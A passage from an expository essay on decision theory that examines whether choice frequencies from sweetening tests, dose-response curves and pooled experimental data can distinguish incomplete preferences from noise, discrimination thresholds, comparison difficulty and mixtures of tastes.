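Ok and Tserenjigmid's third category makes more use of the frequencies. It describes an agent that has complete preferences but sometimes tries an option it likes less. Choice is "compatible with experimentation" if some complete and transitive preference meets three conditions:

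1. The options that the agent chooses most often from a menu are among the best in that menu.
2. If the agent prefers A to B, it chooses A at least as often as B from every menu that contains both.
3. If the agent chooses A more often than B from every menu that contains both and from which it ever chooses B, then it prefers A to B.

A softmax policy is compatible with experimentation, and the resulting ranking is more informative than a universal tie. It orders the options by their utility to the agent, because the agent chooses the better of any two options more than half the time.

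This category can also include a noisy version of the three-option example. Suppose the agent splits evenly between pistachio and each kind of mint, takes mint with chips over plain mint more than half the time, and takes mint with chips more often than plain mint from the full menu. Every probability is positive, so the agent counts as indifferent. But it isn't compatible with experimentation. By the first condition, an even split means a tie, so pistachio must tie with both kinds of mint, and the two mints must tie with each other, but the third condition requires a preference for mint with chips over plain mint.

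This detection depends on two exactly even splits, and small departures from them undo it. Consider again the customer who splits evenly between pistachio and plain mint, but takes mint with chips over pistachio 55 percent of the time and over plain mint 95 percent of the time. Neither logit noise nor any other noise with simple scalability can produce these figures. Experimentation can, as long as the menu of three shows the same order, because the customer could rank mint with chips first and the other two equal. Her choices look suspicious because 55 is so far from 95, but a test that uses only the order of the probabilities doesn't take that gap into account.

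An agent that experiments may still never choose some options. Suppose an agent chooses the best option in a menu 90 percent of the time and the second best 10 percent of the time. Its choices are compatible with experimentation, but once there are three options they are not induced by lack of strict preference. The agent sometimes chooses the worst of the three when it is paired with either of the others, so the Condorcet Axiom requires the agent to choose it sometimes from the full menu, but the agent never does.

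Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that all three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so failing one shows that an agent has some other reason for choosing at random, while passing them doesn't rule that out. They compare the conditions to summary statistics such as a mean or a variance, which give useful information about a distribution but don't determine it. They also leave out other sources of randomness, including changing tastes, mistakes and limited attention.

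### Thresholds of discrimination

Softmax noise escapes the test because it never rules anything out. Another rival does rule options out, and it imitates a preference gap more closely. It is the dull palate of the customer who notices only differences above a threshold δ, a kind of preference that Duncan Luce described in 1956:

A ≻ B if and only if u(A) − u(B) > δ.

A preference of this form is a semiorder. Let the threshold be 1, and let the utilities be 0 for plain mint, 0.6 for pistachio and 1.2 for mint with chips. If the customer picks at random whenever she notices no difference, her choices match the three-option example exactly. These choices rule out indifference and count as induced by lack of strict preference, even though a single utility number describes how good each flavor is for her.

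Ok and Tserenjigmid treat a threshold preference as one kind of incomplete preference, so they don't regard this as a mistake. Their theory isn't meant to separate it from other kinds, but a tester who wants to know whether the agent has a single underlying scale needs to do so. This customer, for example, fails to rank only options that are close in value, and always chooses mint over pistachio once an improvement raises mint above 1.6.

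*Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) combines this 1956 theory of limited discrimination with the theory of error-prone discrimination that Luce published in 1959, which became the foundation of the logit model. The 1956 theory doesn't specify how people choose between options they can't tell apart, while the 1959 theory gives even a hopeless option some chance of being chosen. In Horan's model, the agent first eliminates every option that it can clearly see is worse than another on the menu, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their utilities.

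Suppose such an agent assigns plain mint a utility of 2, pistachio 3 and mint with chips 4, numbers taken from one of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples. One option eliminates another if its utility is more than one and a half times as large. The agent chooses mint with chips over plain mint every time, pistachio over plain mint 60 percent of the time, and mint with chips over pistachio 57 percent of the time. Although it has a complete utility scale, with a threshold and noise, the agent counts as having a preference gap under the one-sided sweetening test.

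A tester can also create a threshold by accident, by disregarding rare choices. This is natural to do because few agents have choice probabilities of exactly zero. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) uses a family of rules from Fishburn (1978) that keep an option only if the agent chooses it at least λ times as often as the most popular option in the menu. With λ close to zero, the rule keeps everything the agent ever chooses, and with λ = 1, only the most popular options. Ok and Tserenjigmid see no general reason to favor one value, so they examine all of them.

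When a logit agent chooses between two options, the rule keeps the less popular one exactly when their utilities differ by at most τ ln(1/λ), which is 2.3 units at τ = 1 and λ = 0.1. Ignoring rare choices therefore turns logit noise into a threshold on a single utility scale, with the same false gaps.

Researchers have also tried to observe people's choice sets more directly. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which subjects could choose more than one option from a menu. In *Identifying choice correspondences*, people chose between four paid tasks. The researchers could recover the full choice sets of 18 percent of them and narrow down those of another 40 percent. Complete and transitive preferences explained 40 percent of the observed choices. Allowing for incomplete preferences or thresholds of discrimination did not raise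 that share, but complete preferences combined with menu-dependent choices explained 96 percent. Indifference was widespread. Using only four tasks may have left few chances for preference gaps to appear, but the result does not support the idea that people's wavering usually comes from such gaps.

### Sweetening both options

The tester can identify the customer with the threshold by sweetening pistachio too. If she always takes pistachio with honey (X+) over plain pistachio, which has utility 0.6, then X+ must have utility above 1.6. Plain mint has utility 0, so she also always takes X+ over plain mint. A noticeable sweetening of pistachio therefore ends her indecision between the flavors, although sweetening mint did not.

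As the inequalities for the dull palate showed, an agent with a fixed threshold on a single scale can't be undecided both between sweetened X (X+) and Y and between sweetened Y (Y+) and X. The sweetened version of the higher-scoring plain option beats that option by more than the threshold, so it beats the other plain option too. With a preference gap, neither sweetened version has to beat the other flavor. Suppose the agent that scores options on two scales puts X at (3, 1) and Y at (1, 3), and sweetening adds 1 to each score. Then Y+ is (2, 4), which doesn't beat X, and X+ is (4, 2), which doesn't beat Y, although each beats its own plain version.

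The sweetener still has to be large enough that the agent always takes the improved version over the plain one, and small enough not to close a local gap. For this two-scale agent, any sweetener below 2 works. If an agent's gaps are closed by sweeteners too small for it to notice reliably, the test will miss those gaps.

Logicians know the condition behind the two-sided test as the Ferrers property. In Horan's notation, if x ≻ w and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z or y ≻ w. Substituting Y+ for x, Y for w, X+ for y and X for z gives the test. Semiorders have this property, and so does the wider class of interval orders. In an interval order, each option occupies an interval on the utility scale instead of a point, and the agent prefers A to B only if the whole of A's interval lies above the whole of B's. The intervals can have different lengths, so a customer might judge mint precisely and pistachio only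 roughly. The two-sided test also detects this kind of customer, because the sweetened version of whichever plain flavor has the higher upper end lies entirely above that end, and so entirely above the other plain flavor.

Semiorders have a second property, semi-transitivity, which suggests a test that changes only mint. Mint gets two noticeable improvements, so that Y++ ≻ Y+ ≻ Y. If the agent has a fixed threshold, Y++ beats X or X beats Y. With the threshold of 1, doubly improved mint might be at 2.4, which beats pistachio by 1.8. This test is weaker than sweetening both options, because a customer whose judgment of pistachio is rough enough can have no preference between pistachio and any of the three versions of mint, even though her preferences fit on one scale. This happens, for example, if pistachio covers everything from 0 to 10 and the versions of mint are at 1, 2 and 3.

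The two-sided test also works for many noisy agents if the tester replaces "always" with a fixed cut-off such as 95 percent. Under simple scalability, if plain mint (Y) is at least as good as plain pistachio (X), the agent must choose Y+ over X at least as often as it chooses Y+ over Y, which is more than 95 percent of the time. If pistachio is better, the same holds for X+ over Y. So an agent with this kind of noise can't produce the pattern of a gap, except by chance in a small sample. For the logit agent with utilities of 0, 3 and 6, adding honey worth another 6 units gives X+ a utility of 9. The chance that 100 trials of each pair falsely show a gap on both sides is below 1 percent, compared with 77 percent for the one-sided test.

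The two-sided test can't rule out a threshold that depends on the pair. Suppose plain mint and plain pistachio both have utility 0, and the sweetened versions both have utility 1. The customer notices a difference of half a point between two kinds of mint or two kinds of pistachio, but between mint and pistachio she notices only differences of more than 3 points. She always takes the sweetened version of a flavor over the plain one, and she never has a preference between mint and pistachio. She passes the two-sided test even though she has a utility for every option.

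Choice sets alone cannot rule out complete preferences. Ribeiro notes that any incomplete preference has a complete counterpart that yields the same choice sets. The counterpart counts A as at least as good as B whenever B is not strictly better than A, so every gap becomes a tie. The strict preferences remain transitive but the ties do not. For example, pistachio ties with both kinds of mint even though one kind of mint beats the other. A result that passes the two-sided test therefore rules out any ranking by points or intervals on one scale, but a tester who accepts intransitive ties can still describe the agent's preferences as complete.

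## Noise and mixed populations that look like incomplete preferences

The two-sided sweetening test leaves one rival explanation, that the agent has a utility for every option but tells some pairs apart more easily than others. The idea goes back to 1958, when the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen described a consumer who can't decide between two bundles of goods because they involve too many trade-offs. Two later versions are recounted by He and Natenzon. In Leonard Savage's, a child hesitates between a bicycle and a pony, and still hesitates when the shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for improvements such as a bell. When made to choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the better one. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky retold the story with a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome and a small cash bonus for going to Paris.

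Tversky also had a model of choice in which a random procedure produces all of these apparent preference gaps, even though every option has a definite total value.

### Elimination by aspects

In Tversky's model, elimination by aspects, each option is a bundle of features, and each feature has a weight. The agent picks a feature at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and discards every option that lacks it. It repeats this until the remaining options have all the same features. When there are only two options, a feature that both have discards neither, so only the others matter:

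P(A,B) = (weight of the features only A has) / (weight of the features only A has + weight of the features only B has).

Let Paris and Rome each have a weight of 1000 and the dollar a weight of 1. Then:

- P(Paris, Rome) = 1000/2000 = 0.5
- P(Paris + $1, Paris) = 1/1 = 1
- P(Paris + $1, Rome) = 1001/2001, or about 0.5002

Under simple scalability, if an agent splits evenly between Paris and Rome, it must be as likely to choose Paris plus a dollar over Paris as over Rome. Here the dollar decides the choice between the two Paris trips but shifts the choice against Rome by only 0.025 percentage points. A tester would need about 16 million choices for a shift that small to equal two standard errors.

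Adding the dollar to Rome gives the same figures in reverse, so this agent passes the two-sided test. It also passes the tests based on choice sets. If a tester offers all three trips at once, the agent never takes plain Paris, because any feature that keeps plain Paris on the list also keeps Paris with the dollar. Even a very large bonus doesn't fully close the apparent gap, because with a bonus of weight w, the agent chooses Paris over Rome with probability (1000 + w)/(2000 + w), which is always below 1 and reaches 95 percent only when w is 18,000.

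But the total weights are 1000 for Paris, 1000 for Rome and 1001 for Paris with the dollar. Whenever two totals differ, the agent chooses the option with the higher total more than half the time. A tester could therefore describe the agent as having complete preferences and an unusual kind of noise.

### A separate amount of noise for each pair

Moderate utility is a general model of that kind of noise. It divides the difference in utility between two options by a distance that measures how unlike they are:

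P(A,B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A,B)).

F is strictly increasing and satisfies F(x) = 1 − F(−x). The distance d is zero only between an option and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. If F is the logistic curve, d acts as a temperature specific to each pair of options. In elimination by aspects, an option's utility is the total weight of its features, and the distance between two options is the total weight of the features they don't share.

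Suppose pistachio (X) and mint (Y) have equal utility and adding chips to mint raises its utility by 0.1. Let the distance be 0.02 between the two kinds of mint and 2 between either kind of mint and pistachio. With a logistic F, the log-odds that the customer chooses mint with chips over plain mint are 0.1/0.02 = 5, so she chooses it 99.3 percent of the time. Against pistachio, the log-odds are 0.1/2 = 0.05, so she chooses mint with chips 51.2 percent of the time. If honey does for pistachio what chips do for mint, the two-sided test with a 95 percent cut-off indicates a preference gap, even though she has a utility for every flavor and mint with chips has a higher utility than pistachio. The apparent gap appears only for small improvements, at least if the distance from pistachio stays at 2, because an improvement worth 10 would give log-odds of 5 against pistachio too.

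Since the tester doesn't observe the distances, it might seem that the model could fit anything. It can't, because of the triangle inequality. Suppose an agent chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, so that u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C). The utility difference between A and C is the sum of the two smaller differences, while the distance between them is at most the sum of the two smaller distances. Hence

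(u(A) − u(C)) / d(A,C) ≥ [(u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C))] / [d(A,B) + d(B,C)].

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the ratios for the two smaller steps, so it can't be less than the smaller ratio. P(A,C) therefore can't be less than the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C). The exact condition, moderate transitivity, is slightly stricter. It requires P(A,C) to be greater than the smaller of the two, unless all three probabilities are equal. If P(A,B) is 0.6 and P(B,C) is 0.8, P(A,C) must be above 0.6, whereas simple scalability would require at least 0.8.

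He and Natenzon proved that moderate transitivity is the model's only testable implication. If pairwise choice probabilities over a finite set of options satisfy it, they fit the model for some choice of utilities, distances and F. With five options, moderate transitivity permits fewer than one in seventeen of the orderings of choice probabilities permitted by the weaker condition that majority choices never form a cycle.

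In a sweetening test, however, moderate transitivity permits almost everything. If the customer nearly always takes mint with chips over plain mint and splits evenly between plain mint and pistachio, the condition requires only that she take mint with chips over pistachio more than half the time, by any margin. An agent with a true gap that stayed at exactly 50 percent would violate the condition, but no finite number of trials could distinguish 50 percent from a figure very slightly above it.

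An experiment on perception shows that people can produce the pattern without any gap in their preferences. In the 1960s, Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had the same area but different shapes, and the inmates split evenly between them. The inmates correctly chose a third, slightly larger rectangle 85 percent of the time over the one closer to it in shape, but only 67 percent of the time over the other. An incomplete ranking can't explain this, because any two rectangles either have the same area or one is larger.

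Another experiment that He and Natenzon discuss found a similar pattern in choices between lotteries, which have no counterpart to the area. The researchers adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to choose either. The students chose an improved version of the safer lottery over the original 95 percent of the time, but over the risky one only 78 percent of the time. Moderate utility fits these figures, and so would a preference gap that the improvement had partly closed.

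### What makes two options hard to compare

Moderate utility leaves the distances open, so a tester could choose them afterwards to fit the data. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, propose a way to calculate them from the options themselves. They make two assumptions. For a given difference in value, similar options are easier to compare than dissimilar ones, and options are easiest to compare when one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. For options with several features, they take the value of the difference on each feature, ignore the signs, and add these up to get the distance. The ease of comparison then depends on

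(difference in total value) / (sum of the differences on each feature).

This ratio is 1 when one option dominates, and close to 0 when large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel out.

Two of their phone plans, A and B, both cost $51.20 a month for someone who uses 12 gigabytes, and a third, C, costs $63.90. Plan A charges $11 a month plus $3.35 per gigabyte, B charges $32 plus $1.60, and C charges $10.50 plus $4.45. A and B are each $12.70 cheaper than C, but A's monthly fee is only $0.50 higher than C's and its usage charges are $13.20 lower, while B's fee is $21.50 higher and its usage charges are $34.20 lower. The ratio of the net saving to the sum of these two differences is 12.70/13.70, or 0.93, for A and 12.70/55.70, or 0.23, for B. Most people can see that A is better than C, but would need a calculator to see that B is.

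A sweetened option dominates its plain version by construction, so the ratio for that pair is always 1, however small the sweetener. The ratio against the other option can be arbitrarily low. A gap produces the same pattern. The agent described earlier scores X at (3, 1) and Y at (1, 3) on two separate scales, and its gap closes once a sweetener adds ε = 2 to both of Y's scores. A second agent adds the two scores together, so X and Y tie at 4 and any sweetener makes Y+ better. For this agent, the value difference between Y+ and X is 2ε. While ε is below 2, the absolute differences on the two scales sum to 4, so the ratio is ε/2. At ε = 2 the ratio reaches 1, because Y+ now dominates X. Although the second agent has complete preferences, its comparison of Y+ with X becomes as easy as possible at exactly the point where the first agent's gap closes. The two agents differ only below that point,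 where the second should choose Y+ a little more often as ε grows.

Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio on 662 choice problems with multi-feature options, 10,923 with lotteries and 1,100 with payments at different dates. In the multi-feature problems, people chose the less valuable option about 5 percent of the time when the ratio was highest and over 30 percent when it was lowest. When they faced the same problem again, they changed their choice less than 5 percent of the time at the highest ratios and over 20 percent at the lowest. They also reported being less sure of their choices when the ratio was low. The results for lotteries and delayed payments were similar.

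The choice problems whose options have several features are the best evidence for comparison difficulty as a rival explanation to preference gaps. The experimenters assigned the values in those problems, so a subject who chose the less valuable option made a mistake. For lotteries and delayed payments, an "error" is a departure from the utility function or discount rate that best fits the subjects' choices. If some subjects had no preference between a larger prize and a likelier one, that method would still count some of their choices as errors.

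### Tastes that shift for both versions at once

Logit noise comes from independent shocks, so plain mint and mint with chips each get their own new shock at every choice. This is odd for two kinds of mint, because if the customer is tired of mint today, she is presumably tired of it with or without chips.

Suppose, then, that on a given visit mint is worth m to her, mint with chips m + ε, and pistachio p, where m and p vary at random from visit to visit. She always takes mint with chips over plain mint, because the shock to m affects both. She takes mint with chips over pistachio whenever p − m is less than ε. The chips therefore raise mint's share against pistachio by

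P(Y+,X) − P(Y,X) = Prob(0 < p − m < ε),

ignoring exact ties. That is the probability that she visits on a day when pistachio is ahead, but by less than the chips are worth. If p and m are independent Gumbel draws with the same center and a scale of 1, and ε is 0.05, mint with chips beats pistachio 51.2 percent of the time and beats plain mint every time. She has a complete ranking on every visit and never picks an option that she likes less that day.

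Swings in taste imitate incomplete preferences better when near ties are less likely. Suppose a customer values mint 5 points above pistachio on half her visits and 5 points below it on the other half. Adding chips worth less than 5 points to one flavor then doesn't change her choice on any visit. She still chooses each flavor exactly 50 percent of the time, a figure that moderate utility can only approach.

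Sharing only part of the shock has a weaker effect. If shocks are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the shocks to the two kinds of mint have a correlation r, the standard deviation of the difference between them is √(2(1 − r)). When r is 0.999 and ε is 0.1, the customer takes mint with chips over plain mint 98.7 percent of the time, and over pistachio, whose shock is independent, 52.8 percent of the time. This model is covariance probit. He and Natenzon show that it is a case of moderate utility in which the distance between two options is the standard deviation of the difference between their shocks. Nested logit, which econometricians use when options fall into groups of close substitutes, is another case.

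### Many people with different tastes

The choices of a customer who swings between mint and pistachio could also come from two customers with fixed preferences. Suppose that half the shop's customers always choose pistachio over mint, with or without toppings, and the other half always choose mint over pistachio. All of them prefer mint with chips to plain mint and pistachio with honey to plain pistachio. In the pooled sales records, customers always choose the topped version of a flavor over the plain one, but split evenly between any mint and any pistachio. If the shop offers plain mint, mint with chips and pistachio together, half choose pistachio, half choose mint with chips and nobody chooses plain mint. On both the two-sided test and the choice-set tests, these records exactly match those of a single customer with a preference gap, though no customer has a gap or ever makes a mistake.

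If the shop records who bought what, it can see that each customer makes the same choice every time. Many datasets don't allow this check, either because each person faced each pair of options only once or because nobody recorded the names. Pooling a language model's answers to differently worded prompts can create the same problem.

Si worked out which pooled data a mixture can explain. The framework, called collective rationalizability, asks whether the pooled probabilities could be a weighted average of individual ones that each satisfy some model, such as simple scalability. It allows any number of types of people, in any proportions. With three options and simple scalability for each person, there is a simple answer. Go around the three options in a circle and add up the probabilities. A mixture can produce the data if and only if

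1 ≤ P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

Someone who never errs and has a strict ranking of A, B and C must agree with one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Each such person therefore contributes 1 or 2 to the sum, so the average lies between 1 and 2. The range doesn't widen if people choose noisily, as long as their choices satisfy simple scalability.

Si's main example comes from an experiment in which 31 people chose between snacks. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 percent and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61 percent. Simple scalability for a single chooser would require the last figure to be at least 84 percent. KitKat may be hard to compare with Fruit Snacks. But the sum around the circle is 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, so a mixture of people with different rankings could also produce these figures. In Si's example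 of such a mixture, 58 percent rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks; 39 percent put Fruit Snacks first and disagree about the other two; and 3 percent rank KitKat first, then Fruit Snacks, then M&M's.

Some patterns do separate the explanations. Three of the patterns in the table below are from Si, and the last is the gap pattern, where A, B and C stand for Y+, Y and X. Comparison difficulty here means the looser "weak utility" model, in which the distances needn't obey the triangle inequality.

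| P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Sum around the circle | Comparison difficulty alone | Mixed tastes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | Yes | No |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 2.2 | No | No |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | Only approximately | Yes |

The second pattern is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, in which three equal groups each rank the options consistently, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The third arises only when tastes differ and some pairs are hard to compare.

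The gap pattern sits right at the edge of what a mixture can do, and no sensible result of a sweetening test falls over that edge. For the sum to exceed 2, P(Y+,X) would have to be lower than P(Y,X) by more than the share of choices in which people take plain mint over mint with chips. In other words, adding chips would have to make people noticeably *less* likely to choose mint over pistachio. So as long as the sweetener doesn't put people off, pooled choices between the three options can't rule out a mixture from above. (The sum can't fall below 1 either if mint wins at least half its comparisons with pistachio and chips are an improvement.)

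Pooled data also can't establish that some comparisons are harder than others in the way moderate utility describes. Si shows that, with up to five options, adding people who satisfy moderate utility to a mixture of people who satisfy simple scalability doesn't widen the range of pooled data the mixture can produce. This result covers a two-sided sweetening test, which has only four options. The first row of the table doesn't fit moderate utility, because moderate transitivity would require P(A,C) to be at least 0.9, so the row needs distances that violate the triangle inequality.

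### Which explanation fits pooled data better

Si compared the models on the snack data, which cover 17 snacks, and on an experiment in which people judged which of two distorted pictures looked more like an original. The table gives the share of option sets whose pooled choices each model fails to fit. The last column gives the share of purely random data on five options that each model would fit, which measures how permissive the model is.

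| Model | Snacks, sets of 3 | Snacks, sets of 5 | Images, sets of 3 | Images, sets of 5 | Random data accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chooser, simple scalability | 41.8% | 99.0% | 29.8% | 92.6% | 0.002% |
| One chooser, moderate utility | 10.7% | 57.7% | 3.4% | 24.6% | 0.5% |
| One chooser, weak utility | 4.0% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 7.3% | 11.7% |
| Mixture, simple scalability | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.8% |

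Differences in taste alone account for nearly all the data in both experiments. The mixture also fits more of the real data than weak utility does, and less of the random data. The comparison with moderate utility is less clear, because the mixture fits the real data better but also fits about ten times as much random data. Some of the failures must also be due to chance, since with only 31 people, each share in the snack data has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

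A separate task gives direct evidence that people's tastes in the snacks differ. In it, the same people said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. Of the 31 people, 26 never changed their answer for either Fruit Snacks or M&M's. Nine of those 26 preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six had the reverse preference. This check isn't possible for the images because the public data don't show which answers came from the same person.

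The study shows that a gap-like pattern in pooled data is poor evidence of gaps in anyone's preferences, but it doesn't show that the subjects' preferences were complete. Each type of person in Si's framework has a utility for every option, so the study didn't test individual gaps as an explanation. If some subjects had gaps and picked at random, their choices could have fitted a mixture just as well.

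### Noise as a way of settling incomplete preferences

Ok and Tserenjigmid show that several of these models, presented so far as alternatives to incomplete preferences, can also be read as incomplete preferences combined with a rule for choosing at random between options the preferences don't rank.

They prove that every elimination-by-aspects model is induced by lack of strict preference, meaning that some regular preorder explains which options the agent ever chooses from each menu. That preorder ranks one option above another exactly when it has all the other's features and at least one more. Paris with a dollar is therefore better than plain Paris, and Rome is unranked against both. On this reading, the weights of 1000 only determine how the agent picks among options that its preferences don't rank, and they aren't values.

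The same holds for additive random utility models, which add a random shock to each option's utility, if the shocks are bounded and can occur in any combination. In this preorder, the agent prefers A to B only if A's utility exceeds B's by more than a threshold, which is the largest shock minus the smallest. In one of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples, three options have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and each shock is either −0.7 or 0.7. The threshold is therefore 1.4, so the agent sometimes chooses the option with utility 1 over the one with utility 2, and 2 over 3, but never 1 over 3. The two-sided test can detect such a threshold, but not elimination by aspects.

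When two options share a shock, the condition that every combination is possible fails, so this case needs a more general theorem. Suppose an agent's ranking varies at random and some option on the menu is not the best under any of the agent's rankings. The incomplete-preference reading works only if a single alternative beats that option under *all* the rankings. The customer with mint moods meets this requirement, because plain mint is never best when chips are available, and mint with chips always beats it.

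Adding a compromise option to the menu can expose some mixtures that sweetening can't. Suppose that half the shop's customers rank pistachio first, strawberry second and mint third, and the other half rank mint first, strawberry second and pistachio third. Strawberry wins half the time against either flavor alone, but nobody takes it from the menu of three. A single customer who had preferential gaps between all three flavors, and sometimes took every option that nothing else beats, would sometimes take strawberry. The test would also expose a single agent that has two scales, picks one at random and takes whatever scores highest on it, though it is hard to say whether that agent has incomplete preferences or a divided mind.

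If preferences are only dispositions to choose, one could conclude that two accounts that assign the same probability to every choice differ only in description. On Thornley's behavioral definition, the customer with mint moods lacks a preference between mint with chips and pistachio, whatever causes her choices to vary. Ok and Tserenjigmid say only that agents choose "as if" they had such preferences, and they show that the same model can be read in two ways. When the shocks are independent and identically distributed, the choices fit both an incomplete preference and a complete preference held by an agent that occasionally experiments.

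The argument that the accounts differ on a matter of fact is that they imply different results if someone does more than offer another sweetener. With a ruler, the inmates would pick the larger rectangle every time. With a calculator, the phone customer would stop choosing the more expensive plan. A shopkeeper who knew which customer had come in, or what mood she was in, could predict her choice. But a person with a real preference gap between two careers might know everything relevant about both and still have no preference. The accounts also differ on whether inconsistent choices are mistakes. Si points out that if people choose inconsistently because a comparison is hard, rather than because the options are close in value, their mistakes may leave them much worse off than simple scalability implies. With a preference gap, picking the less popular option needn't be a mistake.

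The second answer is better for rectangles, phone plans and crowds of customers, where facts other than the choices determine which account is true. Elimination by aspects is a harder case. Someone who knew the whole procedure could predict all the probabilities and still describe the agent in two ways. They could say that it prefers Paris with a dollar to Rome, but so slightly that it chooses Rome almost half the time, or that it has no preference between them. There is nothing more to know than the procedure, so the disagreement is about what "preference" should mean.

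## How far choice frequencies can separate the explanations

Suppose a tester can offer an agent any pair of options as often as she likes, with sweeteners of any size, but records only which option it takes. The table shows the results to expect if the agent takes pistachio (X) and mint (Y) equally often before either is sweetened, and has no bias from a reference policy. The sweetener is small, but large enough for the agent to notice when it compares plain mint with sweetened mint. In the two-sided test column, "gap" means that the agent reliably takes each sweetened flavor over its plain version, but doesn't reliably take either sweetened flavor over the plain version of the other.

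| Explanation | P(Y,X) | P(Y+,X) | P(Y+,Y) | Two-sided test | Response as the sweetener grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit noise | 0.5 | Same as P(Y+,Y) | Above 0.5 | No gap | Smooth rise toward 1 |
| Exact indifference | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | No gap | Immediate jump to 1 |
| Discrimination threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 | 1 | No gap | Flat, then a jump to 1 |
| Pair-specific noise | 0.5 | Slightly above 0.5 | Close to 1 | Gap | Smooth but much slower rise |
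| Mixture of types | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Gap | Steps |
| Local gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Gap | Flat, then a jump to 1 |
| Global gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Gap at every size | Flat |

A gap in the two-sided test rules out logit noise, indifference and a fixed threshold, as the earlier proof showed. Of the four remaining explanations, three predict the same choice frequencies for a small sweetener. The fourth, pair-specific noise, differs only in predicting a frequency above 0.5 by a small, unspecified amount.

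The figures for the two kinds of gap also depend on an assumption about how the agent picks when its preferences don't settle a choice. It might toss a fair coin or lean slightly toward the option with more toppings. Elimination by aspects, read as a rule for settling incomplete preferences, leans toward more toppings. The curve stays flat only if the agent ignores the chips when it picks. A slow rise is therefore weak evidence against a gap, and a flat curve is evidence for a gap combined with a way of picking that ignores the chips.

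### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve shows how P(Y+,X) changes with the size of the sweetener, ε. A tester should also plot P(Y+,Y) for the same sweeteners, because an agent that doesn't care about chips will produce a flat curve too.

A threshold and a local gap both give a flat stretch followed by a jump, but the second curve helps to tell them apart. Suppose a customer notices only differences above δ. She always takes mint with chips over plain mint once the chips are worth more than δ. Plain mint can't be more than δ below pistachio, or she would always have taken pistachio. So she always takes mint with chips over pistachio once the chips are worth more than 2δ. Her flat stretch against pistachio is at most twice as long as her flat stretch against plain mint. The agent that scores options on two separate scales, with X at (3, 1) and Y at (1, 3), has no such limit. It takes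 mint with any amount of chips over plain mint, yet its choice against pistachio doesn't settle until the chips add 2 to both scores. (A customer who judges pistachio more roughly than mint could also exceed the limit, but sweetening the pistachio would expose her.)

Pair-specific noise gives the same kind of smooth curve as logit noise, but stretched horizontally. If the noise between mint and pistachio has a scale of 20, chips worth 1, 10 and 100 raise the share of mint to 51.2, 62.2 and 99.3 percent respectively. Over the first few units of added value, this curve is hard to distinguish from a flat one.

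A mixture's curve rises in steps. Suppose half of a shop's customers prefer mint, 30 percent prefer pistachio by 3 units and 20 percent prefer it by 30. Mint's share stays at 50 percent until the chips are worth 3, then jumps to 80 percent, and reaches 100 percent when they are worth more than 30. In general, the height of the curve at ε is the share of customers who either prefer mint or prefer pistachio by less than ε.

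So a mixture can produce any curve that never falls. With enough types, the steps merge into a smooth rise. If half the customers prefer pistachio by exactly 2 units and the other half prefer mint by exactly 2, the curve matches the two-scale agent's local gap on both sides. If no quantity of topping would change anyone's choice, it matches a global gap. A tester may find it implausible that so many customers have the same strength of preference, but can't rule it out from the curve.

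A tester who accepts the mixture explanation may still be unable to tell which preferences are in the mixture. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) explains that different distributions of preferences can generate identical choice frequencies. For choices between lotteries, only one distribution fits the frequencies if every type maximizes expected utility, but more than one can fit if the tester allows a broader family of preferences.

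### Uneven splits that stay constant

Suppose the customer takes pistachio over mint 70 percent of the time, and adding chips to the mint doesn't change that. She isn't indifferent, because an indifferent customer would always choose the mint once it had chips. But this result is harder to interpret than an even split that stays the same when chips are added.

A 70 to 30 split between pistachio and mint has several possible causes. A noisy customer with a temperature of 1 would choose this way if she valued pistachio 0.85 units more than mint. A reference policy could also lean toward pistachio, 70 percent of a crowd could prefer it, or a customer with a gap in her preferences could pick unevenly. An even split has fewer explanations, because under most models of noise it implies that the two options have equal utility.

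An unchanged split is also less informative when it is uneven. If noise is equally likely to favor either option, an even split can't survive a sweetener, because mint can't equal pistachio in utility both before and after it improves. But a 70 to 30 split can stay constant if the noise shrinks in proportion to the utility gap. Suppose pistachio starts 2 units ahead and the noise has a scale of 2.36. Adding chips worth 1 unit to the mint halves the lead, and if it also halves the noise to 1.18, the split doesn't change. The moderate utility model rules this out when the customer chooses mint with chips over plain mint more than 70 percent of the time, but looser models of comparison difficulty allow it.

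A tester can learn more by adding chips to the mint to try to balance the pair. For a noisy customer with a fixed temperature of 1, chips worth 0.85 would bring the split to 50 to 50, and more chips would put mint ahead. If the split stays at 70 to 30 even when the chips are worth much more than any lead pistachio could plausibly have, noise becomes a poor explanation here too.

### How many choices a test needs

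Small shifts take a great many choices to detect. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power (the chance of detecting a shift that is really there), the number of independent choices needed to tell a probability p from one half is about

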